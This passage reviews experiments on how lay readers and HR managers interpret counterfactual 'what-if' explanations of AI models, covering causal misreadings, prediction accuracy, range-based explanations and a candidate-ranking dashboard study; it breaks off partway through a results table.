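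Sparsity is also a proxy for how easy an explanation is to understand. Researchers prefer short explanations because working memory is limited. Brughmans and colleagues cite this argument, but they also cite studies in which users preferred more complex explanations. They consider the small number of user studies a major shortcoming of the field.

Yu used customers' reviews as evidence of what they had in mind. Customers had praised only 8% to 9% of the aspects that CountER named in their reviews of the product, and the swapping method did about equally well. Random guesses matched at most 0.2% of the time, so the explanations reflected something of the customers' tastes. But a review covers only two or three aspects out of 800 or more, and a customer may praise a phone's camera without knowing or caring why a website recommended the phone. Varasteh and colleagues plan to ask users directly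 whether their explanations are easy to understand and answer the questions people have about a ranking.

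## Experiments on whether lay readers infer causes

A person who reads "five more years would put Çelebi first" may take it as a forecast of what experience would do for Çelebi, not just as a fact about the ranking formula. This causal reading is plausible because people often use what-if statements in everyday life to express and judge causes.

### Counterfactuals and causes in everyday thought

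Byrne's (2016) review of the psychology, *Counterfactual Thought*, illustrates the link between counterfactuals and causal judgments with a runner who takes a painkiller, suffers side effects and loses a race. People who know of another drug without side effects tend to judge that the painkiller caused her to lose. If the other drug has the same side effects, they blame the painkiller less.

In an experiment reported in *Semifactual "even if" thinking* (McCloy and Byrne, 2002), 367 students read about an Olympic runner who chose a well-known painkiller over a newer one, felt sick and drowsy, and missed a medal by a tenth of a second. They rated how far the choice of drug had led to the failure, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 6.23 when they read that the newer drug had no side effects, 5.25 when they read nothing about its side effects, and 4.26 when they read that it had the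 same side effects. McCloy and Byrne think that someone who understands a counterfactual keeps both the real and the imagined possibility in mind. If the outcome changes along with the choice, it seems to depend on the choice.

The students had good grounds for their inference, because a drug without side effects is evidence that the runner's choice mattered. A counterfactual explanation of a model has the same form, but it is evidence only about the model. A reader who reasons sensibly could therefore draw an unjustified conclusion from it.

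Thinking about a counterfactual does not always lead people to infer a cause. Some of the students first had to complete a sentence beginning "if only", and they rated the choice of drug no more causal than did students who skipped this task (5.23 against 5.67, not a reliable difference). McCloy and Byrne suggest that the open-ended task may have let people think about other parts of the story. A dashboard is more like the version in which the researchers supplied the alternative. Byrne also describes a case in which people's counterfactual does not match the cause they name. A drunk driver swerves into Mr Jones, who is driving home by an unusual route. People name the drunk driver as the cause, but they think "if only Mr Jones had taken his usual route".

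Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, questions whether thinking about counterfactuals affects causal judgments more than thinking about facts. In the first of three experiments, 192 students recalled a personal conflict and thought about either what someone could have done differently or what that person had actually done. They then rated how much that person had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame and had control. The two ways of thinking had about the same effect overall, but for conflicts no more than a month old, thinking about the facts led to higher ratings. The other two experiments found no reliable difference either. Mandel argues that "if I hadn't left work late, I would have avoided the accident" and "I left work late, so I had the accident" mean roughly the same thing. If so, other kinds of explanation might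 encourage causal readings as much as what-if statements.

### Advice for a friend

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether explanations of a model change people's beliefs about the world. They recruited 93 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to imagine that their friend Tom wanted advice on how to earn more.

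The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The control group (30 people) heard nothing about AI. The prediction group (31) read about an AI system that predicts whether people earn at least £30,000 a year, close to the UK median in 2020. It predicted that Tom earned less. The explanation group (32) read the same and also received a counterfactual for each feature.

The researchers made up nine features and the counterfactual explanations for the experiment. An advanced degree, such as a master's, and the sector Tom works in could plausibly affect his salary, while owning an office plant or a smart watch probably would not. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to be results of a high salary than causes of one. The other two were hours of sleep and several skiing trips a year. All the counterfactuals had the same form. For example,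 if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

Participants answered three questions about each feature on a scale from 0 to 100:

- *Expectation*: would they expect employees with, say, an advanced degree to earn more?
- *Confidence*: how confident were they in that answer?
- *Action*: would they recommend that Tom start such a degree in the hope of increasing his salary?

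Some of the action questions told participants to assume that Tom had the time and money, so that they would not weigh the costs.

Salary is a good topic because the AI only predicts Tom's pay and doesn't set it. When a bank's model decides on loans, changing a feature may get someone the loan, so a reader could sensibly recommend the change without any view about what makes people creditworthy. But a plant that changes the AI's prediction won't raise Tom's pay unless office plants really raise salaries.

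The explanation group gave higher action ratings than the prediction and control groups (p < .001 for both). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The prediction and control groups gave similar action ratings (p = .74). Expectation ratings were higher in the prediction and explanation groups, which had both heard about the AI, than in the control group, but they did not differ significantly between the first two groups (p = .36).

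People who read the counterfactual about the office plant were more willing to recommend buying one, but they were not significantly more convinced that employees with office plants earn more. This counts against the possibility that the counterfactuals only persuaded people that the features were good predictors. It doesn't rule that out, because with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in how strongly people expected employees with plants to earn more.

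There was no significant effect on action ratings for the degree and the sector (p = .12), but there was one for the other seven features together (p < .001). The control group already gave the degree and the sector high action ratings, which left little room for an increase.

### How large the effect was

Tešić and Hahn report an effect size of η² = .03, so participants' group accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. They call this relatively small and say that the experiment had too few participants for an effect of that size. The features account for part of the remaining variation, since people were far more willing to recommend a master's degree than an office plant.

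The figure also raises a doubt about the p-values. It matches the usual formula for this type of test,

η² = (H − k + 1)/(n − k)

if H is 27, the test result for the action ratings, k is the 3 groups, and n is 837, the total number of ratings (93 people times nine features). This gives 25/834 = .03. With n = 93, the result would be .28, which nobody would call small. The test therefore seems to have treated each rating as if it came from a different person. One person's ratings usually resemble one another, so such a test tends to make differences look more certain than they are. The researchers first tried a statistical model that allows for repeated ratings, but the data did not meet its assumptions. They have published the data, so anyone could check whether the effect remains when each person counts once.

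### A second experiment and a corrective note

In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn divided 271 people into six groups of about 45. Three groups repeated the first experiment. The other three did the same but also read a note. The idea for the note came from research on correcting misinformation and on health warnings.

In the explanation group, the note stated that AI systems learn correlations in data, and that a feature can be correlated with higher salary without causing it. It added that the explanations also described correlations, not the causes of higher salaries. The prediction group's note left out the point about explanations, and the control group's said only that correlation does not imply causation. The note appeared on its own page at the start, with a reminder before the questions.

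The table gives the p-values for the main comparisons. Unless it mentions the note, a group had none.

| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: prediction or explanation | .36 | .31 |
| Action: control or prediction | .74 | below .001 |
| Action: prediction or explanation | below .001 | .02 |
| Action: explanation without or with note | not tested | .01 |
| Action: prediction, or explanation with note | not tested | .63 |
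| Action: control, or explanation with note | not tested | below .001 |

The second experiment replicated the main result that explanations raised action ratings but not expectation ratings. The evidence was weaker, even though the groups were larger. (In the paper's main text, the value .02 is given for the comparison between control and prediction, but in Tešić and Hahn's full table of tests it is given for the comparison between prediction and explanation.) This time the prediction alone also raised action ratings. Merely learning that an AI used a feature seems to have made people more willing to recommend acting on it.

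With the note, the explanation group's action ratings fell to about the level of the prediction group's. They were still higher than those of people who had never heard of the AI, so the note offset the effect of the counterfactuals but not that of the prediction. The note made no significant difference in the prediction group (p = .39). This may be because the explanation group's note had an extra sentence, or because the prediction group had less to correct. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because no two groups read the same wording.

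Participants who have just read that correlation isn't causation may guess which answer the researchers want. But if such guessing fully explained the lower ratings, the notes should also have lowered ratings in the other two groups, where they had no significant effect.

### Does recommending an action show a causal belief?

Tešić and Hahn inferred people's causal beliefs from their recommendations instead of asking them what causes higher salaries, but people can recommend an action for other reasons. In the story, the participant finds the AI while looking for ways to help Tom, so participants could easily take its explanations as suggestions. Telling people to ignore costs prevents one misunderstanding, but it also makes an action worth recommending even if it has only a slight chance of success.

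Counterfactuals also help people plan. Byrne describes research in which people who had thought about how they could have done better on a word puzzle persisted longer with the next ones. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) reports experiments on risky choices in which people switched from the typical choice to one that an AI proposed when the proposal came with a counterfactual. An explanation may therefore make an action more appealing without much changing what people believe about causes.

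The note provides the best evidence that causal beliefs were involved. It lowered the action ratings even though it was only about correlation and causation, not costs or whether to trust the AI's predictions. It did not significantly change the explanation group's expectation ratings (p = .59), so a loss of trust in the AI apparently does not fully explain the lower action ratings. The action question also explicitly mentioned the hope of increasing Tom's salary, so participants who saw no chance of that had little reason to give a high rating. A more direct test would ask participants to predict what Tom will earn a year after he buys the plant.

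It is less clear that the what-if form was responsible. Tešić and Hahn attribute the difference to counterfactual explanations alone, but they compared those explanations only with no explanation. The prediction group read that they did not know how important each feature was to the AI, while the explanation group learned that each feature could change the prediction by itself. The explanation group therefore knew more about the model and also read a different kind of sentence. On Mandel's account, "the AI predicted a low salary because Tom has no master's degree" might have had the same effect. Researchers make causal mistakes with other kinds of explanation too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published papers have treated a feature's weight in a model as its importance for the underlying phenomenon, which none of the standard methods can establish without strong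 further assumptions.

The explanations were also unusual because Tom was apparently so close to the threshold that any of nine changes, including buying a plant, would have taken him over it. Real models may produce more believable counterfactuals. These might be more persuasive, but they would often concern features that people already regard as causes.

Each explanation changed only one feature, whereas a search program often changes several. Tešić and Hahn suspect that longer counterfactuals would affect causal beliefs less, because earlier research found that simple explanations have more influence. Longer explanations might also take more time to read and leave people less satisfied. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for unfamiliar subjects, because they assume people would see only weak links between the features and the outcome. But people who know little about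 a subject may have no opinion about the links, and nobody knows how they would react to an explanation.

### From Tom's salary to Çelebi's rank

Most people already believe that experience helps a career, as they do about a master's degree but not about an office plant. The first experiment found no significant effect for features of this kind, so "five more years" may do little to strengthen a reader's belief that experience matters. The more likely mistake is to overestimate how much the extra years would help, by forgetting that salary demands tend to rise with experience. Tešić and Hahn could not have detected this mistake, because they asked how strongly people would recommend an action, not how large its effect would be.

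The participants were native English speakers in the UK and Ireland, and about three quarters were women. On average, they rated their familiarity with AI just under 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were advising a friend, so their position was closer to that of a careers adviser, or of Çelebi deciding whether to reapply, than to that of a recruiter choosing among applicants. But a recruiter would make a similar causal judgement when telling a rejected applicant what to improve.

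The closest evidence from professionals is a field experiment with 156 counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union, reported in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024). All the counsellors saw a model's estimate of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. At three of the six job centres, they also saw the six features that most influenced the estimate, according to SHAP. These counsellors made worse decisions when a feature's apparent effect contradicted what they already believed. Wan and colleagues think the conflict drew the counsellors' attention to that feature, so that they gave it too much causal weight and neglected others. But the experiment measured decisions and did not ask the counsellors about causes, so this explanation is untested. The counsellors also saw feature importance for one person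 at a time, not what-if statements about a ranking.

As of December 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication of Tešić and Hahn's experiments, and there appears to be no similar published experiment with a ranking or with recruiters. Tešić and Hahn cite Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, as evidence that counterfactuals encourage causal interpretations, but that study is about the role features play in an AI's decisions, not in the world. Dai's thirteen experiments had 2,756 participants in total, but they examined which explanations people prefer, how well people understand an AI's decisions and how they make risky choices.

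### Other ways to correct the reading

Clear explanations may need correction most. According to *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and Sokol, 2023), people are especially likely to read too much into easily understood explanations, such as feature importance, and tend to be overconfident when they do. Wachter and colleagues praised counterfactuals for their brevity and clarity.

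In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who saw explanations, including a counterfactual, of an AI's decisions about credit card limits. When the researchers asked for information that an explanation did not contain, participants often made up a plausible answer without noticing they had gone beyond it. Access to further explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes.

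The researchers then built a chatbot that points out when a conclusion goes beyond the explanation, gives the reason, and provides a different explanation that answers the question. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot made people significantly better at recognizing unsupported conclusions. The study covered feature importance and charts of how a prediction changes with one feature, but not counterfactuals. The mistakes were also about the model, not about causes in the world.

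Tešić and Hahn's note warned readers against a conclusion but gave them no better information about what raises salaries. Such information would be difficult to provide on a recruitment dashboard, because few employers have the causal model it requires.

A note may also lose its effect over time. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers, cites earlier research showing that warnings work only if people notice them, understand them and consider them relevant, and that people start to ignore repeated warnings. Tešić and Hahn's participants finished in less than nine minutes on average, while a recruiter might see the same note under every candidate for months.

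Readers might pay attention for longer to a note about the specific statement than to a general remark about correlation. For example, a note under Çelebi's line could read, "This score assumes the same salary request and the same competitors. It is not a forecast for five years from now." Nobody appears to have tested this kind of wording.

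## Experiments on whether lay readers can predict the model

Researchers measure objective understanding by asking people to predict a model's output for a new case, because the answers can be checked against the model. Tešić and Hahn instead asked people what they would recommend to a friend, a question with no correct answer. Ratings of satisfaction, helpfulness or one's own grasp of the model measure subjective understanding. Many studies measure both kinds of understanding, and the results often conflict.

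### Three kinds of question

Suppose someone has read several what-if statements about the employer who invites everyone with at least 20 points. Researchers could test what this reader has learned in three ways:

- *Predict the output.* Would the employer invite an applicant with three years of experience who asks for €45,000? (Yes, because the score is 60 + 6 − 45 = 21.)
- *Name the change that flips it.* An applicant with one year of experience asks for €46,000 and is rejected with 16 points. Which would lead to an invitation: one more year, €3,000 less or €5,000 less? (Only €5,000 less.)
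- *Pick the features that matter.* Do experience, expected salary and number of languages all affect the decision? (Languages do not.)

A reader can pick the right features without knowing where the boundary lies. Predictions test knowledge of the boundary only for cases close to it, since almost anyone would expect an applicant with twenty years of experience and modest demands to be invited. An accuracy of 60% in one experiment may therefore reflect more knowledge than 80% in another if its cases were closer to the boundary. Questions about changes seem to be harder than predictions. Warren and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people were worse at working out the effect of a change, or finding one that would alter the output, than at predicting an output from the features.

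### "If" and "because"

Warren and colleagues tested 127 people, recruited through Prolific, with a mock app called SafeLimit. The app applies a standard formula to decide whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The five input features are units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the person drank on a full stomach.

In a training phase, participants saw 40 people's details one at a time and answered whether each person was "over" or "under" the limit, or "don't know". They then saw the correct answer with a message that depended on their group. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4, while the causal group might read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. In the testing phase, everyone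 judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

| Group | Correct answers, both phases | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (41 people) | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal (43 people) | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control (43 people) | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group outperformed the control group by 4.6 percentage points (p = .003), or about four cases in 80. The causal group did not differ significantly from either group. Half the people in the cases were over the limit, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

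Participants who read counterfactuals were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the app more than those who read causal statements. But they were not significantly more satisfied than the control group, which read no explanation. The researchers suggest that the causal statements scored badly because they only repeated a number already on the screen, whereas a counterfactual adds a new one.

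Participants did better on gender and stomach fullness than on weight and drinking time. Between training and testing, they improved only on gender and stomach fullness, whichever messages they had read. The researchers conclude that people find categorical features, which take one of a few named values, easier than continuous ones. The number of values a feature takes may matter more than its type. The cases contained 60 drinking times and 36 weights but only four amounts of alcohol, and in testing people did better on amounts of alcohol than on times or weights.

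The choice of cases could also have produced this result. In every case, changing one particular feature would flip the decision, and in the testing phase the instructions named that feature. A woman reaches a higher blood alcohol level than a man of the same weight who drinks the same amount, so whenever changing gender flips the decision, the woman is over the limit and the man is under it. Participants who noticed this could answer every gender question correctly, while no equally simple rule works for weight. But they would have learned a false rule, because the app classifies many women as under the limit.

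*Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2023) extended this work. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), covers the experiment with 127 people and two others with 136 and 211. Warren concludes that counterfactuals improve understanding slightly more than causal explanations do.

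### A familiar app and an unfamiliar one

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, interpret the earlier results more cautiously, as showing that both kinds of explanation helped accuracy equally. They ran four experiments with more than 700 people. Half of the groups used SafeLimit, and the others used ChemSafe, an invented app that decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases with new labels. For example, units of alcohol became pH, and body weight became an occupational exposure limit. The correct answers stayed the same, but everyday knowledge no longer helped.

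Participants first rated the explanations of 16 decisions by the app and then judged 16 new cases, all close to the limit. The explanations gave a direction but no amount. For example, one explanation was that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. The table shows how often participants' answers agreed with the app's.

| Task | SafeLimit | ChemSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the app's decisions | 66% | 56% |
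| Make one's own decision | 63% | 57% |
| Predict an app that is always wrong | 42% | 52% |
| Make one's own decision after seeing an app that is always wrong | 43% | 53% |

In the prediction task with the correct app, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements but predicted equally well with either.

For their own decisions, participants imagined that the details described them and chose whether to drive or handle the chemical. Counterfactuals now produced slightly more agreement with the app than causal statements did (p < .03), but not consistently, doing better in eight of the 16 cases and worse in six. Counterfactuals worked better for cases the app had judged safe, and causal statements for cases it had judged unsafe. In both situations, the more effective explanation mentioned the bad outcome, such as being over the limit. Celar and Byrne think that people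 pay most attention to such explanations.

The app that was always wrong also gave reversed explanations, in which drinking less put people over the limit. If participants had ignored the app's predictions and explanations and answered as the first group did, they would have agreed with it 34% of the time. They actually agreed 42% of the time, so they had apparently learned a little of its strange behaviour but mostly relied on what they already believed. They were also more confident about SafeLimit than about ChemSafe, even though they agreed with SafeLimit less often.

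With ChemSafe, where people had no other information to use, seeing 16 explained decisions raised their accuracy to between 52% and 57%. That is at most about one more correct answer in 16 than guessing would give. Much of the 66% accuracy for SafeLimit therefore probably comes from common knowledge about alcohol.

### Several counterfactuals, or a range

In theory, a second counterfactual rules out some boundaries that fit the first, but it also gives people more to read. In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) compared one counterfactual with several in a loan scenario. They worried that several might confuse people who knew neither machine learning nor lending, so they designed an interface that helped users compare them. People who saw several scored higher on objective understanding and were more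 satisfied.

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, replaced the single point with a range for every feature. For Çelebi, a point would be "4 years and €48,000", and the ranges could be "4 to 8 years and €40,000 to €48,000". Every applicant whose values fall within both ranges scores at least 20, whereas an ordinary counterfactual gives no such guarantee for other applicants.

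In the experiment, 252 participants from the United States saw explanations of rejected loan applications as tables, sentences or number lines. They answered twelve questions, four of each type: which change would most likely get the application approved, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application would be most likely to lead to rejection if it changed.

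| Measure | Single point | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Subjective understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Random guessing would probably have given a little over 4 correct answers, so people shown a single point did only slightly better than chance. Their comments help explain this, since 45 of the 125 described judging whether an application was close to the approved one, and a nearby application can still lie on the wrong side of the boundary. One wrote of checking whether the numbers were "close enough". Among the 127 people shown ranges, 59 described checking whether the values fell inside them, and 42 described looking for the feature with the least room to change.

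The form of presentation made no significant difference to understanding. People took about six minutes with number lines and eight with sentences.

This is the largest effect in any of these experiments, but the test favoured ranges. The explanation stayed on the screen, and the researchers built the answer options by adjusting values around it, so people with ranges could often look up the answer without remembering anything or forming a picture of the whole model. A range can also mislead readers who assume everyone outside it fails. An applicant with 10 years of experience who asks for €55,000 falls outside Çelebi's range on both features but scores 25.

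Some explanations accurately reflected the model but recommended a lower income or a larger loan. Of the 252 participants, 69 said they did not understand why the model favored particular values, and a few suspected the lender of preying on poor applicants. An explanation can describe a boundary correctly and still seem wrong to readers who expect the model to follow common sense.

### Letting readers set the controls

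Huang and Grote proposed that people should be able to ask a model their own what-if questions. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving people more control over the search for counterfactuals improves their understanding. Earlier experiments with interactive explanations had mixed results, and in many of them the interactive version also gave people more information. Kölmel and colleagues tried to vary only how much control people had.

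The 64 participants were students in technical or engineering subjects, about half of them in computer science. All had passed a comprehension check about counterfactuals and the software, which six others failed. Most knew little or nothing about explainable AI, but 16 reported profound knowledge of AI in general. Recruiters or loan applicants might well find the task harder.

The data had no subject matter, so the students could not use prior knowledge. Each case had five numbers, labelled A to E, and a random forest used them to predict whether an outcome F was 0 or 1. A, B and C determined F. D and E were related to each other but had no effect on F.

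For 30 minutes, the students explored ten cases that the model had placed in class 0. Each click produced ten counterfactuals from a modified version of DiCE, with a dash for every unchanged feature. Sliders could make the program more or less likely to change a feature, or exclude it. The sliders stayed in a neutral position for one group, the program reset them at random with each click for another, and the third group set them by hand.

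The students then said which features influenced F, predicted F for three new cases, and twice chose the change most likely to flip a prediction.

| Measure (group average) | Fixed | Randomized | Set by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that matter (out of 5) | 3.86 | 3.95 | 3.52 |
| Predictions (out of 3) | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Changes that flip the prediction (out of 2) | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
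| Total objective score (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence about the features (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Cases selected plus clicks for counterfactuals | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Seconds per case | 64.7 | 114.1 | 51.8 |

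(The published table has the labels for predictions and changes the other way round. This must be a slip, since nobody can average 2.45 on two questions.)

Students who set the sliders themselves explored about twice as much as the fixed group and excluded a third of the features, perhaps to make the task simpler. The randomized group spent the longest on each case, possibly looking for a pattern in the random settings. But the three groups did not differ significantly in objective scores, satisfaction or confidence. Students who set the sliders reported more frustration than both other groups and more mental demand than the fixed group.

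Guessing would give 4.7 points if each feature counted as a yes-or-no question, and all three groups did much better than that. The fixed group's figures imply that each student clicked about 30 times in half an hour, which gave them some 300 counterfactuals to learn from. These students could also notice that D and E usually had dashes. For students with other slider settings, a dash was harder to interpret because it could mean that the program had been set to leave the feature unchanged.

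With about 21 students per group and scores that typically varied by 1.5 points, the experiment could easily have missed a half-point difference, so it does not show that control is useless. The model was also simple enough to learn without sliders, as Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend controls with guidance, such as a hint about what a particular setting would help the user test. Huang and Grote's case worker, who knows which questions to ask, could also provide this guidance.

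### Liking an explanation and being able to use it

| Comparison | Difference in correct answers | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual or no explanation (Warren and colleagues) | +4.6 percentage points | Not significant |
| Counterfactual or causal (Warren and colleagues) | +2.2 points, not significant | More satisfaction and trust |
| Range or single point (VanNostrand and colleagues) | +31.5 points | More subjective understanding, satisfaction and trust |
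| User-set or fixed sliders (Kölmel and colleagues) | −3 points, not significant | Less self-rated understanding |

Accuracy improved most when people were given more information about the boundary. Changing "because" to "if" had little effect on accuracy, but it clearly affected how much people liked the explanation. Students with fixed sliders rated their understanding more than a point higher than students who set the sliders themselves, although the two groups scored about the same. Kölmel and colleagues see this as a possible case of the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

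Ratings were a better guide to people's scores in the loan experiment, where subjective understanding and confidence together accounted for 24% of the variation in scores. However, this analysis pooled people who saw points with people who saw ranges. Ranges raised both scores and ratings, so the link may be weaker among people who read the same kind of explanation. A company that compares two explanations by asking users which they prefer could easily choose one from which they learn nothing extra.

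### Standard quality measures and people's preferences

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people prefer counterfactuals that make small changes to few features, which search programs are usually designed to find. In a pilot study, 20 online workers imagined that a lender had rejected them and chose between two ways to get the loan. They preferred the closer counterfactual in about 64% of cases and the one with fewer changes in 69%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

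The researchers had also weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. People's choices matched these weights only 36% of the time. One participant, for instance, would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

In the main study, 41 people each did two interviews of about an hour. The researchers used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. The ordinary distance to a counterfactual is the sum of the scaled feature changes. For the personal distance, the researchers weighted each change by how hard the person found it before adding them up. In the second interview, people chose the counterfactual with the smaller personal distance over the one with the smaller ordinary distance 80% of the time.

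The same adjustment could change the advice given to Çelebi. With years divided by 3 and thousands of euros by 10, the €4,000 salary cut counted as a distance of 0.40 and two more years as 0.67. If Çelebi finds it twice as hard to accept less money as to wait, the cut counts as 0.80, and "two more years" becomes the nearest counterfactual.

People also rejected changes beyond certain limits. One person could not imagine raising their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Rounding the numbers made no difference. A model that first removes unacceptable options and then picks the one with the smallest personal distance predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but the researchers had developed it from the same interviews.

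People don't seem to aim for the smallest change when they make up counterfactuals themselves. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a computer's mistakes by editing handwritten digits and simple drawings. Participants made larger edits than necessary, which brought the image closer to a typical example of the other class.

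These studies measured what people want or produce, but not what they learn. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. That makes sense, because the closest counterfactual lies at the boundary. The best counterfactual for giving someone advice may differ from the best one for showing them how the model works.

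### From two-way decisions to rankings

All the models in these experiments chose between two outcomes, so participants never had to consider a rival. A comparable test for a ranking would need questions about the pool, such as whether Çelebi would still come first with five more years if Tranh asked for €3,000 less. The answer is no, because both would have 26 points. A reader who knew the scoring formula perfectly could still get this wrong by forgetting that the cut-off moves when a rival's score changes.

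The finding about ranges should apply to rankings to some extent, since it concerns how people compare a case with a stated limit. But a range for first place is valid only for the current list, and participants in the loan experiment did not have to use ranges that could become invalid.

The SafeLimit results suggest that tests on recruiters could mislead. Recruiters, like drivers thinking about alcohol, already know the subject, so they may predict a ranking correctly from their own ideas about good candidates. To measure what the explanations add, researchers would need a control group that doesn't see them, or a model that departs from common sense. The students who learned most about an unfamiliar model saw hundreds of counterfactuals, while a recruitment dashboard may show only one or two per candidate.

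## An experiment with 410 HR managers reading a candidate ranking

Kalff and Simbeck, of HTW Berlin, showed the three applicants, Muster, Tranh and Çelebi, to 410 HR managers in Germany. The what-if statements in this experiment were about a ranking rather than a two-way decision. The managers rated the display more highly when it included these statements, but those who rated their own knowledge of AI as low answered fewer questions about it correctly. How much this matters for counterfactual explanations depends on what the questions covered.

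### The vendors' dashboards

Kalff and Simbeck began by examining the dashboards that HR software companies use to advertise their AI functions, mostly on their own websites. They reproduce three examples, from CVViz, HRpuls and EDLIGO. Most of the dashboards had no notice that AI had produced the results and no explanation of scores such as an employee's predicted performance or risk of leaving.

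The CVViz dashboard ranks applicants and gives each one a grade and a "skill match". The top applicant has an A but a much lower skill match than the applicants below. The dashboard doesn't show how the software sorted them, so a recruiter can't tell whether another criterion outweighed skills or the software made a mistake.

Kalff and Simbeck suspect that vendors often leave out explanations deliberately. Advertising pictures are weak evidence of this, because a vendor may simplify a screenshot to make it more attractive. The researchers say only that ambiguities are bound to occur if the real tools resemble the pictures.

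### Four versions of one ranking

The experiment used a mock-up of part of the CVViz dashboard with three applicants. The plain version had columns for rank, name and skill match. Each of the other versions added one column.

| Applicant | "Important features" | "What if?" | "Ranking criteria" (for the whole list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Muster | Expected salary, work experience | Lower rank if expected salary is above €49,000 | More than 5 years of experience |
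| 2. Tranh | Qualification, skills, training on the job | Higher rank if expected salary is below €53,000 | Expected salary below €50,000 |
| 3. Çelebi | Expected salary | First place with 5 more years of experience | Additional qualifications |

Listing the important features is a simple form of feature importance that leaves out weights and directions. For example, "Expected salary" appears beside both the top and bottom applicants, so a reader has to guess whether it helped or harmed each of them.

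Muster's what-if statement describes a fall in the ranking, Tranh's describes a rise, and only Çelebi's gives a specific position. None of them includes the condition that the other applications stay the same. The published mock-up also has no column for current salary demands or experience, so a manager could read that Muster would drop if he asked for more than €49,000 without seeing how close his current demand was to that figure.

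### The managers and the test

The experiment was part of a longer survey about AI in HR departments. Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, report that a certified sampling company ran it in February 2025, after a trial with 15 people. The researchers excluded 17 of the 427 participating managers because their answers were implausible. More than a fifth of the respondents said their department used no AI tools, so a dashboard like this one may have been new to them.

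The researchers measured AI literacy with 15 items from SNAIL, the "scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy". Each item completes the sentence "I can …", for example with "explain how machine learning works at a general level" or "name weaknesses of artificial intelligence". The items cover technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application, but people who scored high on one of these tended to score high on the others.

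Kalff and Simbeck divided the scale into three equal intervals, which put 91 managers in the low group, 185 in the medium group and 134 in the high group. The published figures imply average answers of about 1.6, 3.1 and 4.2 on a five-point scale.

Every manager saw the plain version first. The researchers then randomly assigned 136 managers to a version explained with important features, 138 to one explained with what-if statements and 136 to one explained with ranking criteria. Managers rated each version they saw for trustworthiness, transparency, comprehensibility, usefulness and how well they could act on it.

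They also judged five factual statements about each display, answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". "You can't tell" was correct when the display didn't support a definite yes or no. Guessing at random would give about 1.67 correct answers on average.

### Better ratings, mixed scores

All three explanations raised the average rating (p < .001 for each). It went from 2.81 to 3.10 with what-if statements, from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, and from 2.85 to 3.11 with ranking criteria. Despite random assignment, the groups had already rated the plain display differently (p = .03), so the what-if group's final rating only matched the important-features group's initial rating.

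Kalff and Simbeck conclude that managers need at least moderate AI literacy to benefit, because the increases were significant in the medium and high groups but not in the low group. But the low group's ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, not much less than the high group's 0.3 to 0.4. The low group was also the smallest, with only about 30 people per version, so a rise of the same size was less likely to be significant.

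The next table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the explanation.

| Self-rated AI literacy | Important features | "What if?" | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 (p = .41) | 2.93 → 2.36 (p = .031) | 2.73 → 2.17 (p = .03) |
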